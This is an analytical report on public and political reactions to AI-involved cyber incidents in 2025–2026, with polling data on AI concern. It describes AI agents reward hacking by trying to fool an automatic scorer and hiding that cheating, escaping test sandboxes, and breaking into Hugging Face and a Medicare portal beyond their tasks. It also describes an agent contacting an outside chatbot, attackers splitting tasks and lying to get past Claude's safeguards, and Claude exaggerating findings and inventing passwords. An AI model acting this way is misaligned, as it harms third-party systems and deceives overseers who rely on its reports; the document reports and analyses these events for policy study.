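In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged "with high confidence" to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how the group used Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run code with little human direction. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

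The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped each target's network, searched it for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

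Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. That share of the labour is weak evidence of who was in control, since choosing a target and approving a break-in take only minutes. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the hackers had to check its results.

Security specialists complained that Anthropic had published no technical details that would help others detect the hackers. One consultant called Anthropic's report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack. Others doubted that AI had changed hacking as much as Anthropic suggested. In CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*, Andy Piazza of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that AI lets less skilled people attack but has not produced new kinds of attack. Albert Ziegler of XBOW, which sells an AI tool for finding security flaws,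 said that agents lose track of long tasks and often need human feedback.

Anthropic had conceded some of this by reporting that the hackers relied mostly on freely available tools. Doubts about what AI agents can do have since become less credible. In July 2026, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

It remains harder to check who was behind GTG-1002. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) reports that China's foreign ministry objected to "accusations made without evidence", and that Anthropic's report did not explain how the company had identified the hackers. A month later, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress that the hackers' hidden network pointed to China and that their targets matched known Chinese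 targets. He said they also kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays. This evidence is suggestive, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it.

### What American politicians wanted

Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded to the disclosure by calling for tougher regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun thought companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to get rules that would disadvantage open models. Meta had released open models, so he also had an interest in the dispute.

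Three Republican chairmen in the House of Representatives emphasized China more. In a letter asking Anthropic's chief executive to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) said the campaign showed what Chinese hackers could do with American AI "even when providers maintain strong safeguards". The wording largely excused Anthropic, and the chairmen praised its "central role" in detecting the hackers. OpenAI was treated much more harshly after Tumbler Ridge, but eight people had died there, and OpenAI had not volunteered what it knew.

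Graham testified for Anthropic on 17 December. The transcript (*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026) and CyberScoop's report show that lawmakers and witnesses wanted different things.

| Proposal | Who argued for it | What it would control or improve |
|---|---|---|
| Tougher AI regulation | Murphy, before the hearing | AI companies |
| Automatic flags on suspicious requests | Representative Seth Magaziner | Anthropic's safeguards |
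| Government testing of models | Graham | Knowledge of what models can do |
| Limits on chip sales to China | Graham and Representative Shri Thanedar | China's access to computing power |
| More sharing of information about threats | Graham, Thanedar and Representative Josh Brecheen | Detection of hackers |
| AI tools for defenders | Graham and Google's Royal Hansen | Vulnerable software |

Magaziner and Graham disagreed about how hard it had been to fool Claude. Magaziner, a Democrat, thought a request to look for weaknesses in a network should have raised alarm immediately. Graham replied that the hackers had made a sophisticated and well-funded effort to get around the safeguards. Anthropic looks like a victim if only a powerful state could have misled Claude, but it looks more to blame if a simple lie was enough, because any criminal could tell one. Both accounts have some support, because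 the hackers lied about their jobs and hid behind a network of accounts.

The hearing gave the rivalry argument mixed support. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired it, said that "this is not about slowing innovation" and spoke of America's role as the sole superpower. He also urged people to forget politics and treat the matter as a national security issue, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. But Democrats did not rally behind the president. Thanedar criticized Donald Trump for agreeing to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China, and Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the federal cybersecurity agency had lost hundreds of staff.

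These complaints contradict the second premise but support the third, because both men accused Trump of weakening the country. Trump had approved the chip sales only weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, which also shows that naming China as an attacker does not guarantee a tougher policy towards it.

Graham's testimony combined safety with rivalry. He wanted the government to test powerful models and to restrict China's access to chips so that the United States would stay ahead. He said powerful models could soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". Two weeks earlier, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, had appeared at the Senate hearing *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). Limits on Chinese developers would also protect Anthropic from competition, so its warnings about China deserve some of the caution that LeCun urged about its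 safety warnings.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for continuing to release models that hackers could misuse, arguing that defenders need the same abilities. After the campaign, it also improved its systems for detecting hackers. One attack can therefore lead a company both to strengthen its safeguards and to argue for more powerful AI.

The campaign is a weak test of how the public would react to a foreign attack, because Anthropic did not name the victims and nobody lost power, fuel or medical care. If an attack shut down hospitals, the public might demand retaliation more strongly, but the failure of the company's safeguards would also be harder to excuse.

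### Foreign attackers and public opinion

Shandler and colleagues asked people which incidents they would call cyberterrorism, but not what they wanted their government to do about them. *Wargames as Data* (2023) reviews survey experiments on whether people would support their own country using cyberattacks. Some experiments found support, some found reluctance, and others found that support depended on who was responsible, how serious the attack was or how people saw the risk. According to the review, such surveys are short, and people may describe their ideals instead of what they would really support. Surveys also cannot show how the other country would respond.

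People's views on military AI offer indirect evidence. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The researchers estimated how support changed with each one-point increase in another attitude, holding the rest constant.

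| Attitude | Change in support for military AI |
|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Readiness to use military force | +0.17 |
| Belief that AI is risky | +0.10 |
| Confidence in international rules and institutions | +0.10 |
| Principled opposition to machines that kill without human control | −0.01, which could be chance |

The third result is the most relevant to rivalry. People who saw AI as riskier were slightly more willing to let the military use it, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that people who think AI is powerful may not want their country to fall behind, or that some people see AI as important in both its benefits and its harms. In either case, fear of AI does not necessarily lead people to want less of it.

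Distrust of a particular rival mattered much less. Trust in China had no clear link with support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. People who distrusted Russia were more supportive in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, but moving from complete trust to complete distrust would raise support by only about 0.2 to 0.3 points.

The survey took place two months after Anthropic's disclosure, but it included no questions about that campaign and has no earlier results for comparison, so it cannot show whether an attack changes anyone's mind. Someone who supports military AI may also want strict rules for commercial chatbots. Researchers could run an experiment that names a foreign attacker to only some participants, then measure views on retaliation, military spending and safety rules separately.

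### New accusations in 2026

Anthropic has continued to report misuse of its models. Malpedia, a research catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 numbered groups under Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The numbers do not show how many of the groups worked for governments.

The sharpest dispute between the United States and China that month was about copying AI. La Nación (2026) reported that on 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing.

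KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. This dispute was about who would lead in AI and started without an attack, so rivalry after an AI-enabled attack may partly reflect existing competition.

### The US–China incident channel

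Seventeen days after the distillation accusations, the United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House announced both on 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and China confirmed them the next day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI".

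Neither government named a particular event as the reason for the agreement. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the summit that the two sides were discussing uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* adds that he proposed an incident-reporting system to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and that concerns also included biological misuse and threats to infrastructure. Xi stressed that AI must stay under human control.

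Bessent's reasons fit the hotline precedent, because uncontrolled agents and terrorists could harm either country. His reasons don't support the idea that one state's attack on another leads the two to cooperate. The GTG-1002 campaign had become public ten months earlier, and China had denied involvement.

The agreement did not restrain AI development in either country. Trump said the next day that the United States was too far ahead to share its advances, and that AI had taken up little of his talks with Xi. Before the summit he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results might be close to the most the two countries could manage. He said China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up.

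After the summit, the governments had still not said what counted as an incident, which agencies would run the channel or how it would work, and they left the next round of talks for November. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

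The channel could be most useful when a government cannot tell an accident from an attack. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might suspect the US government. A prompt warning could stop them from retaliating, if they believed it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents could also include deliberate attacks using AI. The channel might help the two governments trace a criminal group. But it offers little protection against campaigns like GTG-1002, because a government that denies spying has no reason to report its own operation.

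## Break-ins by AI agents that no person ordered

AI agents that nobody controls were one subject of the talks between the United States and China. By then, about 700 of OpenAI's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face without any person telling them to. The break-in looked like an attack, but nobody meant to cause harm, so it is hard to classify as either an attack or an accident.

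### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires agents to find and exploit software flaws, and switched off safeguards that normally stop its models from doing such work. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated test environments, but many got out and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

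OpenAI asked outside researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the break-in. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reported that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected to such tests.

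Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It suspected an AI agent but did not know whose. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day and publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI discovered its role only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

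OpenAI (2026) first said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had broken in to get the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded otherwise after studying more than a thousand transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and the break-in seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

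The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the break-in as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected it to help with the cheating and because they tended to help other agents. This reasoning is evidence of a goal, though it does not prove that AI agents have intentions as people do. It gives little sign that they wanted to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

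The three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI limited most of their work to a single week in July, could remove confidential information from their report, and excluded the question of whether its safeguards were adequate. Their report is therefore better evidence of what the agents were trying to do than of whether OpenAI was negligent.

The evidence of negligence comes from other sources. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own report showed that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher later found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. He argued that catching this could have prevented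 the July break-in.

### Other companies and a Medicare portal

Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reported that Meta employees had complained that the company's Muse agent read private messages, and that Google's Gemini agents were involved in an unsanctioned attempt to hack a non-profit organisation. Meta called the Muse cases "isolated incidents". They also seem less serious than the break-ins, because an agent that reads messages on its owner's device has not broken into anyone else's computers.

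The most politically damaging of the other incidents happened in Australia. On 19 June OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

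OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed a government inbox for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that the government caused some of the later delay. Staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

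### Accident or attack?

By the definition used here, the Hugging Face break-in was an accident, because no person or group meant to cause the harm. OpenAI set impossible tasks, switched off safeguards and missed earlier warnings, and these mistakes support that label. The social scientist Hannes Cools objected to the idea that the AI had acted on its own. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). He added that the agents were following instructions. OpenAI had told them to look for complex ways to attack a system.

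However, OpenAI had not told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to leave the test environment. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the same newspaper that the AI had done the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". The Medicare breach is even harder to explain as a case of an agent following instructions, because OpenAI had not asked that agent to hack anything.

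The break-in also differed from a mechanical failure such as a burst pipe, because the agents chose a target, tried new methods when others failed and worked on hiding their cheating from the scorer. Although they apparently had no malice, they broke in on purpose, just as a burglar who wants only the jewellery still breaks the window on purpose.

A break-in that no person ordered can amount to an attack by the AI agent and still be an accident on the developer's part. The security specialist Bruce Schneier compares a company that releases an AI agent to the owner of a dog that bites someone. "You can't say 'not my fault, the dog went rogue,'" he told the Daily Caller News Foundation. People also say that a dog attacked somebody without meaning that its owner did.

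This combination of attack and accident could give an event unusually high signal value, because an AI agent, unlike a faulty machine part, may try to get around the repair. According to a legal complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, an agent escaped from its test environment on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours.

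AI agents can also repeat a fault on a large scale, because a company may run thousands of copies of one model. During the main phase of the break-in, 533 agents were active on their message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. People might therefore expect an AI system both to adapt like an attacker and to fail repeatedly like a badly designed machine.

### What each label implies for blame

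If the break-in was an accident, the main question is whether OpenAI was careless. Cools thought that treating it as an attack by the agents shifted some of the blame from the company to AI itself. Union Carbide similarly tried to shift blame after Bhopal by accusing a disgruntled employee. But OpenAI had trained the agents, designed the test and run the computers, so it could hardly present itself as a victim.

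Criminal law is poorly suited to attacks that no person ordered. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told the hearing on 30 September that criminal statutes traditionally depend on proving human intent. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, described the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it".

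The next day Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would expose companies to civil and criminal liability if agents they build or operate hack something, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The law firm also notes that one of the biggest AI providers has rewritten its contracts to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. In a legal dispute over an agent, either the developer or the business that used it may therefore be held responsible.

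OpenAI mostly described the break-ins in terms that suggested accidents. In July it announced an "unprecedented cyber incident". In August its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* called the models' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of their attempts to pass the test. The company also described the break-in as a "warning shot". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary committee that the Medicare breach was an example of AI agents being used "in an accidental way", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

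Others were more willing to use the word "attack". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the break-in "an attack unlike anything we've seen before", and Wijk and colleagues also used the word. The Straits Times wrote of "rogue" agents and "malicious activity", but ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* described a security test "gone wrong". Willison, a programmer, called the break-in an "accidental attack".

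A third label, "loss of control", avoids the question of intent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used it in November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A United Nations scientific panel defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The label draws attention to both the technology and whoever should have been controlling it.

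California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in an attack but still blamed OpenAI for it when he sued the company on 16 November. He said the attack was "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). In his complaint he also called it "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. No court has yet ruled on his claims.

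### Concern without a human attacker

No government, criminal gang or individual ordered the Hugging Face break-in, as AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* points out. Unlike Anthropic after the GTG-1002 campaign, OpenAI therefore had no outside enemy to blame. It deactivated the experimental model that had done most of the hacking, but this reassured people less than an arrest might have, because OpenAI had other powerful models and could train more.

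OpenAI's defence may even have spread the concern. The company responded to Bonta's lawsuit by saying that it was being singled out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". This suggests that the fault lies in the technology rather than in one careless company, even if it may be a fair complaint about the lawsuit. Similarly, a design flaw found in one reactor makes people worry about others that share it.

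### Pauses, inquiries and proposed laws

People have largely responded to the break-ins as one would expect after an accident such as Three Mile Island, with inquiries, pauses and demands for safer operation, although some of these had other causes.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Form | Connection with the break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| House "kill switch" bill | 23 July | Bill | Direct |
| Two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training | August | Company measure | Partial |
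| Security standards for AI agents | 3 September | Bill | Direct |
| OpenAI's framework for disclosing incidents | 17 September | Company measure | Direct |
| Wider pause at OpenAI | Late September | Company measure | Direct |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary agreement | Indirect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | 1 October | Bill | Direct |
| Australian taskforce and review | After the September notification | Inquiry | Direct |
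| California's lawsuit | 16 November | Lawsuit | Direct |
| National investigations board | November | Bill | Partial |

OpenAI's first pause had at least two likely causes. Reuters reported that before announcing it, the company had also warned that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking. In late September OpenAI announced a second, broader pause for its most capable models. Press Trust of India connected the second pause with the agent that had contacted a chatbot, while AP connected it with agents that had probed US government websites. On either account, the behaviour of AI agents caused it.

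The White House accord is harder to connect with a particular event. President Trump and six technology companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. It followed calls by the heads of leading AI companies for a coordinated slowdown. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (bdnews24, 2026) links those calls to incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in.

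The first bill in Congress appeared two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility. According to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), it would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. The speed suggests that its sponsors had been working on the idea before the break-in, much as Congress drew on older proposals after September 11. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that two other members introduced a bill on security standards for agents six weeks after the first bill.

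A later House bill would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI, in the way accidents are investigated. The board would look for causes, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The Trump administration had dismissed the members of a similar board in January 2025. METR has also called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

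Congress has moved more slowly than the TSA did after the Colonial Pipeline attack, perhaps because the TSA already supervised pipelines. Senators were still debating who should be liable for an AI agent's actions more than two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Companies have so far acted faster than lawmakers, but they can also reverse their measures more easily.

Rivalry with China affected the debate even though China had no part in the break-in. At the Senate hearing, Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried about falling behind. But Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. People can therefore raise the same objection to restraint after an accident as after a foreign attack.

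Some politicians also responded as they might have to an attack. In November, senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the White House to develop defensive AI tools more quickly, along with strong security standards for AI agents. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models to help it improve its defences. More defensive AI could make future break-ins harder, but it would also increase the use of the technology that had caused the problem, just as the anthrax letters led to more research on anthrax.

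### The Australian inquiry

Kwon travelled to Sydney to answer questions from the parliamentary committee. Its chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable". Kwon apologised and admitted that OpenAI's response was "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it would now notify those affected even with only partial information. As in the Tumbler Ridge case, much of the criticism concerned what OpenAI had known and failed to report.

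The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review after learning of the breach. It is also considering compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, a measure OpenAI supports. Information Age writes that the breach gave the government "more fuel" to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, which suggests that the breach strengthened an existing plan. Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. This may be sensible, but potential victims would then pay for part of the remedy.

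### Concerns that were already there

The break-ins strengthened older complaints about AI companies. In June 2024, current and former employees had warned publicly that financial interests could weaken oversight. That September, a former OpenAI researcher told the Senate that the company put speed ahead of thorough testing. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) lists these and other warnings, and reports that several former colleagues of Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, privately told him their worries after the Hugging Face break-in.

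The disputes continued inside OpenAI and Anthropic, where employees were arguing in late November over whether to release their next models or even to train new ones, Portfolio reports. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to strengthen safety. It is unclear how much of this caution came from the break-ins, because many of the details came from unnamed sources and employees had worried about growing capabilities for years.

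At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users when California sued, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's lawsuit instead concerns how OpenAI tests models before releasing them to the public. If the state wins, a court could order the company to change how it develops AI even where no customer has suffered harm.

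### Little physical harm and a short record

None of the break-ins described here is known to have caused physical harm, so the public reaction to them is a poor guide to how people would react if an agent shut down a hospital. The victims were also mostly websites and technology companies, and few people would fear losing those as much as losing electricity or water.

Less than five months passed between the Hugging Face break-in and early December 2026, so nobody can yet say whether concern will last a year. Later disclosures will complicate the answer. OpenAI reported six more incidents on 17 September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) and four more by 16 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It rated two of the October cases critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after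 they happened. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public by mid-November. If the company publishes the rest gradually, old incidents could keep renewing public concern even if its agents stop breaking into other people's computers.

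## What polls and experiments show about concern over AI after an attack

The lawsuits and bills that followed the shootings and break-ins show what officials wanted, but they are weak evidence of public opinion. Polls are better evidence if they repeat the same question before and after an event. Several such polls show that Americans have become more negative about AI since 2025. None links the change to an attack, and one of the few series that span the Hugging Face break-in hardly changed.

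### Before and after three events

The most useful dates are January 2025 (the Las Vegas explosion), February 2026 (the Tumbler Ridge shooting) and July 2026 (the Hugging Face break-in).

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives results since 2021 on whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes respondents more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers whether respondents think AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports on a similar question from Gallup and Bentley University. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos question about AI's effect on society.

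| Pollster and answer | Earlier reading | Later reading | Event in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, more concerned than excited | 51% (2024) | 50% (2025) | Las Vegas |
| Pew, same question | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | Tumbler Ridge |
| Gallup and Bentley, more harm than good | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (May 2026) | Tumbler Ridge |
| Quinnipiac, more harm than good | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | Tumbler Ridge |
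| Quinnipiac, same question | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Hugging Face |
| Reuters/Ipsos, negative effect | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | None of the three |

The largest rise in Pew's series came before all three events. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The release of a popular product may therefore have worried more people than any later attack.

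Pew's average held steady between 2023 and 2026, but the share of concerned Democrats rose from 46% to 56% while the share of concerned Republicans fell from 59% to 49%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* describes a similar split. From 2023 to September 2026, concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. An attack that frightened people regardless of their politics should have raised concern in both groups, though the political changes could have hidden a small effect.

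Quinnipiac's readings on either side of the Hugging Face break-in are close enough for the difference to be chance. The smallest change that two polls can reliably detect is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

where p is the share giving the answer and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 people in March, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, and 1,202 in September, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. With p at 54%, the threshold is 3.8 points, and the weighting that pollsters apply raises it somewhat. The fall of two points may therefore mean nothing, but a true rise of more than about three points is unlikely. The question may also be a poor test of this event, because few people would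 expect a break-in at a software platform to affect their daily lives.

The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is also within sampling error if the August sample was about as large as September's, which was 1,277 people. Both surveys were taken after the break-in. Between the two, a researcher publicly left Anthropic over fears for humanity's survival, and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, which 69% of respondents said they had followed in the news.

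The rises in the Quinnipiac and Gallup series before the summer of 2026 are too large to be chance. Quinnipiac's figure rose 11 points in the 11 months to March 2026, a period that includes Tumbler Ridge but also the Palm Springs bombing, Anthropic's disclosure of the GTG-1002 spying campaign and much news about jobs. Pew's figure rose only two points over roughly the same period. One reason may be that Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% of respondents chose in June 2026. Someone who has become more worried about AI but still finds it exciting can keep choosing that answer, leaving Pew's main figure unchanged.

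Pollsters agree more about the level of concern over AI than about how fast it has grown. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random, excluding polls that anyone can sign up for. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. He also notes that in 2021 Pew gave a short definition before asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the earliest result is not strictly comparable with the latest.

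### When the pollsters were in the field

Polls taken soon after an attack may not measure the reaction to AI's role in it, because the public may learn of that role later. The Tumbler Ridge shooting happened on 10 February, but the public learned of the shooter's ChatGPT account 11 days later. YouGov (2026) polled Americans from 13 to 16 February and found that 58% had little or no trust in AI. This result is a baseline, since the poll ended before the public knew of the link to a chatbot. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, partly before the disclosure and partly after it. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that 40% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one.

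The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the same questions in two surveys of about 1,300 people each, but comparing them would miss most of the reaction to either the ChatGPT disclosure or the Hugging Face break-in. The first survey ran from 17 February to 20 March, mostly after the disclosure. The second ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI accepted responsibility for the break-in.

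### Job losses and other explanations

Fear for jobs grew over the same period. Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among Democrats, the group whose general concern also grew, it rose from 58% to 75%. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that growing majorities in the March Quinnipiac poll feared for jobs and education. Local disputes over data centres may have added to the hostility. In a poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), more people named higher electricity costs as their main concern (29%) than job losses (21%).

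However, job fears cannot explain every increase in concern about AI. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race had grown since March 2025, while the share of people who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry had fallen. Attacks could be one cause of the growing concern, but so could warnings from scientists, films or people's own experience of the technology.

### Canadian opinion after Tumbler Ridge

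Canada, where the shooting happened, is the most likely place for it to have changed opinion, but pollsters there asked different questions before and after it. In August 2025 the polling company Leger found that 85% of Canadians thought governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use, according to CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026). After the shooting, the Angus Reid Institute found that 68% wanted governments to regulate AI and technology companies heavily, even if this slowed development (Western Standard's *POLL*). The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that support fell, because "heavily" and the mention of slower development make the second proposal harder to accept.

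Narcity's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids* reports that in a May 2026 Leger poll of 1,848 Canadians, 69% wanted to restrict access to AI chatbots for children under 16, and 70% wanted to restrict their access to social media. A Leger executive suggested that the Tumbler Ridge shooting might have contributed to the worry, along with American court verdicts against Meta and Google, but Leger had not asked people for their reasons. The nearly equal figures suggest general unease about children online more than a reaction to ChatGPT's part in the shooting.

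LeBrun (2026) reports in *Federal Budget Announces Billions to Boost AI and Build Data Centres* that a poll had found by November that Canadians saw AI as one of the greatest threats to their country. The government was spending heavily to promote AI at the time, as the title indicates. Even if the shooting contributed to public concern, that concern had not turned the federal government against AI.

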